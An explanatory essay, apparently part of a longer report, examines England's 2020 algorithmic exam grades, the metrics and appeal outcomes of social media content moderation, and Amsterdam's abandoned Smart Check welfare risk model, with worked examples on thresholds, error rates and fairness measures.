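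The INSS did not dispute the findings. The auditors set a 180-day deadline for all twelve recommendations, including one to ask claimants whether they understood the forms.

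## England's 2020 exam grades, a statistical target that was met

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to grade pupils whose exams the government had cancelled because of the coronavirus pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. The A-level results of 13 August came close to that target, but three days later Ofqual decided to abandon the model.

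Pupils usually take A levels at 18, and universities base their offers on them. The same model covered GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, but Ofqual dropped it before those results came out.

### What Ofqual had to achieve

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that it had first proposed socially distanced exams and then delayed ones, according to the transcript in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). Its third proposal was calculated grades, along with a teacher's certificate that would not imitate an exam grade. Taylor said that Williamson chose calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further. On 16 March, two days before the announcement, Ofqual had warned that moderating teachers' estimates would be "challenging, if not impossible", according to an MP quoted in Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020).

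Ofqual had good reasons for the target. Pupils from 2020 would compete for university places and jobs with pupils from the years before and after, who would lose out if the 2020 grades were inflated. Ofqual also had a legal duty to maintain standards from year to year. The same law required its grades to command public confidence, but Ofqual could not measure confidence as precisely as it could check standards against past results.

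Ofqual consulted the public. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) records that 89% of respondents agreed with its aims, the first of which was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved. Only 54% agreed with relying more on statistics than on teachers' grades. People who supported a method in June could still reject the grade it gave them or their child in August.

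### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, along with the pupil's rank within the school. Ofqual trusted the ranks more. In earlier studies, about half of teachers' estimates were exactly right and a third were too high, but the estimates correlated with real grades at 0.76 to 0.85. The model therefore used the teachers' rankings and ignored their grades, except in small classes.

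The school's past results determined how many of each grade its pupils could receive. For each grade, the model calculated the share of this year's pupils who should reach it or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who reached that grade in the subject. The term q − p adjusts for a stronger or weaker class, where q is the share expected to reach the grade this year and p is the share expected in earlier years. Both are based on the pupils' previous exam results and how similar pupils did nationally. The value r reduces the adjustment when many pupils have no previous results on record.

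In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's former pupils had a B or better. Based on their earlier exam results, 43.7% of this year's class of 35 were predicted to do the same (q), compared with 38.3% of the former pupils (p). Earlier results were available for 89% of the class (r), so the model added 89% of the 5.4-point difference to the school's past figure, which gave 47.5% (P). The 17 highest-ranked pupils therefore got at least a B.

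Grace, an invented pupil, is in a history class of 20 at a school with weak results. Her teacher ranks her first and expects an A*, the top grade. Of the 60 pupils who took history there in the last three years, nine got a B and nobody did better. Each of those classes had one pupil with GCSE results as good as Grace's, so q equals p and the model makes no adjustment. It allots the class three Bs and nothing higher. Grace gets a B, two grades below her teacher's estimate. Her teacher could not have raised the grade by submitting anything different, because the teacher already ranks Grace first.

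She would do better if the earlier classes had each had an average pupil in her place. In the national table that Ofqual used for its example, 79% of pupils with GCSE results in the top tenth got an A or better, compared with 4% of pupils just below the middle. Having Grace in the class then adds about 0.75 of an A, which rounds up to one. It adds only 0.36 of an A*, which rounds down to none. (The example leaves out a last step, in which exam boards moved the grade boundaries to match a national prediction for each subject.)

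Ofqual knew about pupils like Grace and thought they made up about 0.2% of the total. If that share held for A levels, there were roughly 550 of them. Taylor told the Education Committee that identifying them required human judgement, so Ofqual planned to contact likely cases on results day and encourage them to appeal. The model also made no adjustment for schools whose results had been rising. Ofqual's reason was that very few schools had shown a consistent trend.

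### How accurate was it?

Ofqual tested 11 or 12 models by using each to predict the 2019 results, which it already knew. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen model placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual found that the model predicted the exact grade about as often as an examiner's marks ordinarily lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's.

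These tests favoured the model because they assumed that teachers had ranked every pupil correctly, which the correlations above make unlikely. "Within one grade" also counts a B in place of an A as a success, although a pupil can lose a university place over that difference. The comparison with marking is fair as a measure of how often grades are wrong, but an examiner's mistake concerns something the pupil wrote, which a second examiner can reread, whereas Grace had no paper to reread.

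The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, nearly all of them by one grade, and raised 2.2%. These are the cumulative results for England:

| Grade | 2019 exams | 2020 model | 2020 teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |
| C or above | 75.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% |

The model's results were a little higher than in 2019, mainly because of an exemption for small classes.

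### Who gained from the small-class rule

Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where pupil numbers were small, because the results of a few past pupils are a poor guide to the next pupil's grade. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry in the earlier years, which stays low if either number is low. Below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model combined teachers' grades with statistical predictions, and above 15 it did not use teachers' grades.

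Suppose a school has four Latin pupils this year and had 12 over the previous three years. The harmonic mean of those two numbers is 6, so the teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 6)/(15 − 5), or 90%. Grace's history class has a size of 30 by the same measure, so her teacher's A* gets a weight of zero.

Because teachers' grades were generous on average, the rule favoured subjects with small classes. The share of Latin pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics. Ofqual could have offset this by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided that would be unfair to those pupils.

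At private schools, which tend to have small classes, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools started from a much higher level, so in proportion both they and the comprehensives gained about a tenth, while the colleges, with their large classes, gained almost nothing. Taylor's defence was that private schools would have had an even larger advantage if Ofqual had used teachers' grades for everyone. That may be right, but college students who had lost a grade would more naturally compare themselves with private-school pupils who had kept theirs.

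### Three days in August

Before England's A-level results came out, Scotland abandoned its own calculated grades, and Williamson responded by promising that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual doubted that mock results were reliable enough, but it agreed rules for these appeals with Williamson's office and published them at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. According to Taylor, Williamson phoned that evening to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at around ten and took the rules down.

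The board expected that appeals would eventually give 85% to 90% of pupils their teachers' grades, and that the rest would miss out only because they had no suitable mock result. On Sunday evening it decided to use teachers' grades for everyone. Pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The share of A-level grades at A or above was therefore at least the 37.7% in the table, so the final grades missed the target that the model had nearly met.

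Taylor told the MPs two weeks later that the fundamental mistake had been "to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public". The committee had warned in July of "inaccuracy and bias", as reported in Schools Week's *Grading system risks ‘inaccuracy and bias’ against disadvantaged pupils, MPs warn* (2020). In a November statement from the Education Committee (2020), its chair, Robert Halfon, accused Ofqual of ignoring repeated warnings.

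The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed the models used in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The models differed in design, but all four failed to command public confidence, so the details of Ofqual's formula cannot be the main explanation. The review found that regulators had checked results mostly for whole groups and done little human review of individual grades before release. They had tested whether the public accepted the process more than whether it accepted the effects on individuals. They also withheld the full method until results day, partly to avoid worrying pupils and influencing teachers' grades.

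The statistics regulator thought a key cause of the anger was the belief that poorer pupils had lost out. Education department figures appeared to support that belief. Compared with teachers' grades, the model lowered the share of poorer pupils getting a C or above by 10.42 percentage points, and the share of richer pupils by 8.34 points. Ofqual answered that the gaps between the two groups' final grades were much the same as in earlier years. The figures and Ofqual's answer can both be true if teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils, which some earlier research suggests. The model preserved an existing inequality, and people saw it lower the grades of pupils who were already behind.

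The statistics regulator also concluded that the staff had acted with honesty and integrity. In the Australian and Dutch cases, by contrast, officials were trying to recover money and often treated people as suspects. Nobody at Ofqual wanted to punish pupils, and its staff resolved several design choices in pupils' favour. A system can evidently lose public acceptance even when the officials running it are not hostile to the people it affects.

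In October 2025, Sir Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had warned Williamson the model would cause "serious unfairness" for hundreds of thousands of young people. He said Williamson replied that Coles might be right but that it was too late. Williamson did not recall this, Tes reported, but he conceded that there had been too much "groupthink" about standardised grades. The inquiry published its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), in November, but it appears not to have published its findings on the exam grades yet.

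The statistics regulator based its review on published documents and meetings with the exam regulators. The review is good evidence that the grades were politically unsustainable, but it cannot show how many people lost trust in Ofqual or for how long. There are clearer signs that the loss of trust spread to other automated systems. When the government cancelled exams again in January 2021, Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

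### The pupil and the population

Taylor gave the MPs an example that explains much of the reaction. The example has 1,000 pupils, each with an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B. All 1,000 can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade pupils, but a model that reproduces a normal year has to give 200 of them a B.

The example also shows that Ofqual could not give every pupil their most likely grade and also match the national distribution. Each pupil's most likely grade was an A. If all 1,000 pupils receive an A, 800 grades are right and 200 are too high. If the model lowers 200 pupils' grades to match the usual total, the choice of pupils is arbitrary, since by assumption they all had the same chance of an A. About 160 of those 200 would have got their A, and about 160 of the 800 who keep an A would have missed it. Only about 680 grades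 are now right, although the number of As matches the usual total. Teachers' rankings reduce the problem where some pupils are stronger than others, but teachers cannot predict which pupils will have a bad day in the exam.

More accurate grades would answer only part of the complaint. Grace's B came largely from the exam answers of 60 strangers rather than her own, and she could not have changed it by working harder. In 2020 emails released in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), one writer warned that students would be "judged on their schools’ prior attainment and not on individual merit". An exam also lets a pupil present her own evidence, and experiments on being heard suggest that people value that chance for its own sake. On this view, a method that predicts grades well for a group can still be an unacceptable way to grade an individual pupil.

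The model in effect set a different grade boundary for each school, although the teacher's ranking in 2020 was a judgement of the pupil's own work. Ofqual could reply that ordinary exams are less individual than they look, because examiners use statistics on the national cohort to set grade boundaries every year and luck with the questions affects the result. Those boundaries still apply equally to every pupil who sits the same paper, and exam luck doesn't systematically work against the best pupil at a weak school.

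The problem lay mainly in Beetham's second level of legitimacy, because the grading rules conflicted with a widely shared belief that pupils should earn their own grades. Ofqual was following a ministerial direction and published rules, whereas Robodebt's debts had no legal basis.

### The case against teachers' grades

The teachers' grades that replaced the model's were also unfair, in ways that were harder to see. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. A teacher who did this for Taylor's 1,000 pupils would wrong none of them, but would give 200 an advantage over pupils from other years. Some schools also graded more generously than others, and Ofqual had not had time to train teachers to a common standard. Halfon (2020), in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*, reported concerns about another bias, that teachers underestimate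 high-achieving pupils from poor families, who were among those the model treated worst.

These are strong objections to using teachers' grades without moderation, but they do not justify using the model, because there were alternatives. Ofqual originally proposed letting pupils sit exams, and a teacher's certificate would at least not have been presented as an exam grade. Even with the model, staff could have reviewed the largest drops in grades before results day.

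The public accepted teachers' grades more readily, but this is weak evidence that they were fairer, because unfairness in teachers' grades was harder to notice. Grace could compare her B with her teacher's A* and see what she had lost. But if a strict teacher gave one pupil a B and a more generous teacher at another school gave an equally good pupil an A, the first might lose a university place to the second without ever learning why.

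## Content moderation, judged by the volume removed

Social media companies decide millions of times a day whether a post breaks their rules, and they leave many of these decisions to software. The companies are private, unlike the exam regulator and the benefit agencies, but governments now set deadlines for some removals and require companies to explain nearly all of them. For years, the published figures mostly measured how much the companies had removed. In December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first gave a global figure for how often its removals were correct.

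### What companies count

The simplest measure is the number of items removed. Companies also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed items they found before any user reported them. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 24% to 95% in about two years, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*. Meta still uses this measure, and says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

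Neither figure includes violations that nobody found, and both count a wrongly removed post as a success. Two other measures partly address these problems. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to violating content, so it reflects what a company has missed. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of removed posts against the company's own policies. Precision therefore measures how well Meta applies its rules, and a high score will not reassure a user who thinks a rule is unjust.

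### One threshold and a billion posts

Moderation software typically scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule, then removes those above a threshold. Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day, of which a million break the rules. At a cautious threshold, the software catches 60% of the violating posts and wrongly removes one in 20,000 innocent ones. At an aggressive threshold, it catches 90% but wrongly removes one in 2,000. Users report one in eight of the violating posts the software misses, and staff remove those.

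| | Cautious threshold | Aggressive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts the software removes | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| Innocent posts the software removes | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| All posts the software removes | 650,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Violating posts the software misses | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Precision of the software | 92% | 64% |
| Proactive rate | 93% | 99% |

A manager judged by volume or the proactive rate will prefer the aggressive threshold. It more than doubles removals, but 450,000 of the 750,000 extra posts removed break no rules. Even at the cautious threshold, the proactive rate is 93%, although the software finds only 60% of the violations.

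The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which a company that counts removals never has to estimate. If leaving a violating post up is k times as bad as removing an innocent one, removal is better when the probability of a violation is above 1/(k + 1), by the same calculation as for the Dutch compensation claims. The extra posts in the example have a 40% chance of being violations, so removing them makes sense only if k is above 1.5. k is probably higher than that for death threats and lower for artistic nudes.

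### Where the state comes in

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly regulates how companies explain and review their decisions. A company must tell users why it removed or restricted their content and let them complain for free. If the complaint fails, users can go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the reporting duties, which include the error rates of automated moderation. Large platforms report every six months, and since February 2026 they have had to use a common format.

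Online platforms also send each explanation to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion explanations from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. Many decisions have little to do with speech, since unsafe or prohibited products were the second most common type of violation. The state also orders few removals directly. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their decisions under their own terms and conditions.

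In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image shared without the subject's consent, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, a consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and sent warning letters to a dozen companies the next day. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the law requires "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies but does not make clear what that means.

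The law firm Reed Smith points out in *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* that the FTC can easily detect a violation, because one complaint showing a valid removal request and an image still online is enough. The FTC (2026) set up its complaint site for people whose requests a platform ignored or who found no way to make one, not for people whose lawful pictures a platform removed by mistake. A company therefore has good reason to grant doubtful requests. For intimate images this may be the right choice, because the harm can grow with every copy. But users who lose lawful pictures will probably blame the company, even though the law gave it the incentive.

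### Appeals and reversals

Users in the EU have appealed 165 million content moderation decisions to the platforms since the Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, using the largest platforms' reports, that they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million appealed decisions, or 39%, in the second half of 2025.

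These rates do not measure errors in moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many people with a good case never appeal. The rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube may make fewer mistakes or may be less willing to admit them, and a company's review of its own decisions cannot show which. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports of other people's content.

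The independent bodies seem much harsher, but a user can win a dispute there without anyone looking at the post. By Maynard's count, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the same half-year, and 85.5% went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of several such bodies in the EU, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. When it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

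A default win does little for a user, because the decisions do not bind the platforms and a default leaves open whether the post broke a rule. People whose accounts had been suspended fared worst. More than 5,000 of them submitted a dispute that the centre could accept, but it received the evidence in fewer than 150 cases and overturned 35% of those suspensions. Frustrated users write to the centre every week. They have a right to independent review, but they can do little to contest a decision while the company keeps the evidence.

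### Meta's admission about mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate behind this decision, that one or two in every ten of the millions of items the company removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake. The estimate excludes action against mass spam. Meta kept its automated searches for illegal content and severe violations but would rely more on users to report lesser ones.

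EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and that removals for bullying or harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta said its mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that the company did not explain how it had calculated this.

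The digital rights group SMEX objected that Meta had also changed how it assesses hate speech, so the figures from before and after may not be comparable. If a company decides to allow a certain insult, posts containing it no longer count toward removals or the prevalence of violations, but the people they insult can still read them.

Social Media Today argued that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. The number of mistakes does fall, but precision improves only if the posts a company stops removing were more doubtful than the rest, as in the move from the aggressive to the cautious threshold. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision that quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% and 92% by mid-2026, so roughly one removal in ten was still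 wrong. Meta has halved its error rate if the true rate in December 2024 was two in ten, but little has changed if it was one in ten.

Meta emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The same quarter's errors can look much worse as counts. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across the two.

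### Does fair treatment reduce rule-breaking?

Procedural justice research predicts that people who feel fairly treated are more willing to follow the rules afterwards. Platforms record what users do next, so they are a good place to test this.

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, surveyed people soon after Twitter made them delete a tweet for hateful conduct, abuse or promoting self-harm. They matched the answers to Twitter's records of later violations. Of the 186,405 users who saw the invitation, 10,487 (5.6%) began the survey, and 22% of these broke a rule again within 90 days. Users who considered the process fair reoffended less often, with a standardised coefficient of −0.07 in the main model (the abstract gives −0.05). At a 22% reoffending rate, users who rated fairness one standard deviation higher were about two or three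 percentage points less likely to reoffend. The model explained 3% of the variation in reoffending.

Users' fairness ratings were more closely related to how Twitter had treated them (0.52) than to whether they agreed with its decision (0.35). Feeling respected had the strongest link of any single element, although no employee had spoken to the users. But the study is correlational, and people who already intend to follow the rules may also judge the process more favorably.

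An experiment on Facebook by Tyler and colleagues avoids that problem. They randomly chose some users to learn about the platform's rules in the week after a removal. SMGI's *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide that Katsaros co-wrote at Yale Law School, calls the resulting increase in rule-following "small but significant". These users also appealed less, which the guide counts as support for procedural justice. But the lesson could have led them to think either that the removal was right or that an appeal was hopeless.

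Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteers moderate most discussions. Users who received an explanation for a removal had fewer posts removed later. The researchers estimated that explaining every removal could reduce the likelihood of another by 20%, and explanations from bots worked as well as those from people. But moderators had chosen when to explain, and may have done so more often for users they expected to listen.

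Most people who break a rule soon stop without any special treatment, so it is hard to tell whether removing a comment changes its author's behaviour. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not violate its policies again within 60 days. Someone who posts an insult during a heated argument will often calm down whether or not the comment is removed. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the Reddit debating forum ChangeMyView, separated the effect of a removal from the circumstances in which the comment was posted. For three of its four hypotheses, the researchers could not attribute the changes in behaviour to the removal.

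A fall in violations can also mean that people are commenting less. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) compared comments that scored just above a deletion threshold with nearly identical ones just below it, which makes the comparison close to a randomized experiment. Over the next seven days, first-time offenders whose comments the software deleted had 0.12 fewer interventions than the 0.23 averaged by users just below the threshold. They also wrote 4.6 fewer comments than the usual 13. Interventions fell by about half, but interventions per comment fell by only about a quarter, so much of the improvement came from people commenting less.

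Two studies from 2026 link moderation to users' later behaviour but do not settle the causes. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes research on about 10,000 Reddit users. Those whose posts moderators removed later broke fewer rules, especially if they had received an explanation. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Users complied more and withdrew less after a message from a bot than after one from a named moderator or a shared team account. For serious violations, longer explanations could backfire. The bots may have done better partly because they handled more trivial matters, such as a missing tag. The researchers also identified bots only by their usernames.

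Explanations are therefore worth giving, especially since software can send them with little effort, but their effects on behaviour are mostly small or uncertain. None of these studies shows that users who obey a company also accept its right to decide.

### What victims see

People harmed by a post also judge a company by what it leaves up. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of the decisions to leave reported content online that it could review, compared with 52% of removals. For decisions to leave up reported hate speech, including attacks on Roma people and migrants, the figure was 70%. These numbers show that companies also make many mistakes by removing too little, but not which kind of mistake is more common overall, because people and organisations chose which cases to bring.

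People can want both fewer wrongful removals and more protection. The EFF, an American digital rights group, supported Meta's aim of making fewer mistakes but condemned the company for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. More than half of the rule-breaking Twitter users in Katsaros's survey considered it very or extremely important to feel safe on the platform.

Meta's decision to wait for reports also moved work from the company to the targets of abuse. A teenager whose classmates mock her in dozens of posts must now find, read and report more of them herself. Ana faced a similar administrative burden when her agency left her to disprove a debt, except that the teenager must do this work to get a decision at all.

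These are good arguments for removing more of some kinds of content, but not for judging companies by the number of removals. In the worked example, victims benefit because missed violations fall from 400,000 to 100,000, but the rise in total removals consists mostly of innocent posts. Prevalence is closer to what victims need, but it is an average over all views. If a man sends his former girlfriend's intimate photo to 40 of her colleagues, prevalence will not noticeably change. She needs the photo removed soon after she requests it, so the 48-hour deadline is a better proxy in her case than any count of removals, provided that someone also checks how many requests were false.

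### From platforms to public authorities

Katsaros and colleagues point out that public authorities, as part of the state, have a legitimacy that private companies may lack. People may also feel less connected to a platform than to their country. Lind and Tyler argued that respectful treatment matters because it shows people that they belong. If so, a government agency might gain more from it than Twitter did, though studies of platform users alone cannot test this.

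The arithmetic of thresholds applies to any agency that searches for something rare, such as fraud. If the agency investigates more people, it should check how many of the additional suspects are guilty, because most of them may be innocent even when the average over all suspects looks acceptable. Agencies could also recheck a sample of their decisions and publish the estimated number of mistakes, as Meta does. It would be better for outside reviewers to do the rechecking, since an agency, like Meta, has an interest in a good score.

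Other lessons do not carry over to government. Unlike Meta, which can rewrite its own rules, a benefit agency must follow the law. Facebook users can also leave and post elsewhere, but claimants who give up on the only agency that pays a benefit go without it. An error rate that is tolerable on a platform can therefore be unacceptable in a government office. Meta presented mistakes in about one removal in ten as progress, while the judge at Brazil's federal audit court considered a similar rate among automatic benefit denials too high.

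## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a risk model for selecting which welfare applications investigators should examine. Its designers estimated how often the model would flag people wrongly, whereas the officials behind Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had not tracked how many innocent people they pursued. The designers also compared those rates across groups, disclosed how the model worked and consulted welfare clients. The city tested Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it.

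Much of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Its main article is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters several versions of the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent back the totals.

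### How the model chose applications

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

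Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, the last because they can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so officials can see what raised a score. These explanations can be clear but unconvincing, because having lived at several addresses is not evidence of an incorrect application.

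The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that over half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from a group in which problems were unusually common. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on old investigations could also learn the investigators' prejudices.

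### Four ways to measure bias

Lighthouse compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

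Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Wrongly flagging the same share of each group is a reasonable aim, but it can leave honest people at unequal risk. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 applications in the first group and 600 in the second contain a real problem. If the model wrongly flags 150 people in each group, the city's measure is 15% for both. But the first group has 500 honest applicants and the second has only 400, so an honest person's risk of being investigated is 30% in the first group and 37.5% in the second. If f is the share of a group wrongly flagged and p is the share with a real problem, an honest member's risk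 is f/(1 − p). Two groups with the same f and different p therefore have different risks unless f is zero.

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality out of the inputs had not prevented the nationality disparity, because other inputs can be associated with nationality. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

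To correct the model, the designers reweighted its training data. Suppose the data cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and officials found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 problem cases. The designers adjust the weights of applicants without problems in the opposite direction, so each group still adds up to 100. A model trained on these data is less likely to penalise traits that are common among non-Western applicants.

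After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the designers had corrected only for nationality. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the model's bias against full-time parents. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a study at the city, completed in October 2020, in which a researcher named Goedhart had already concluded that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises".

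The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, did not. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every combination is impractical because the groups soon become too small to give reliable results.

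### Results of the live pilot

Before the pilot, the city described Smart Check in a public database of government algorithms. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, presents the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, and left these claims in place.

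The model did not perform as expected in the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations than the caseworkers' screening had, and each investigation was about as likely as before to find a problem. The bias also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

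The city had trained the model on people with unusually many problems, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which likely explains the extra investigations. The city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, the model might wrongly flag 72 men and 88 women, a difference of 22%. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in nearly one such pilot in five.

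The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. There, the city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more credible because Lighthouse published its data and method, while the city's summary gives no figures. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results, given how small the pilot was.

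The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city could compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' earlier results on different applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and his team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project instead, and the city council agreed the following April. He later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

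### The objection to being treated as suspects

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other citizens. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and answered its questions. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

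The council objected to specific inputs, such as year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's figures, caseworkers flagged about 70 people in every 1,000, and just over half of the investigations found nothing. Even a perfect model would have spared only about 40 people in 1,000 a needless investigation, and it would have had to score all 1,000 as possible suspects.

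The city responded by removing age and some other variables and taking more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it continued with the project. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. If he was right, the consultation could improve the model but was unlikely to stop the project.

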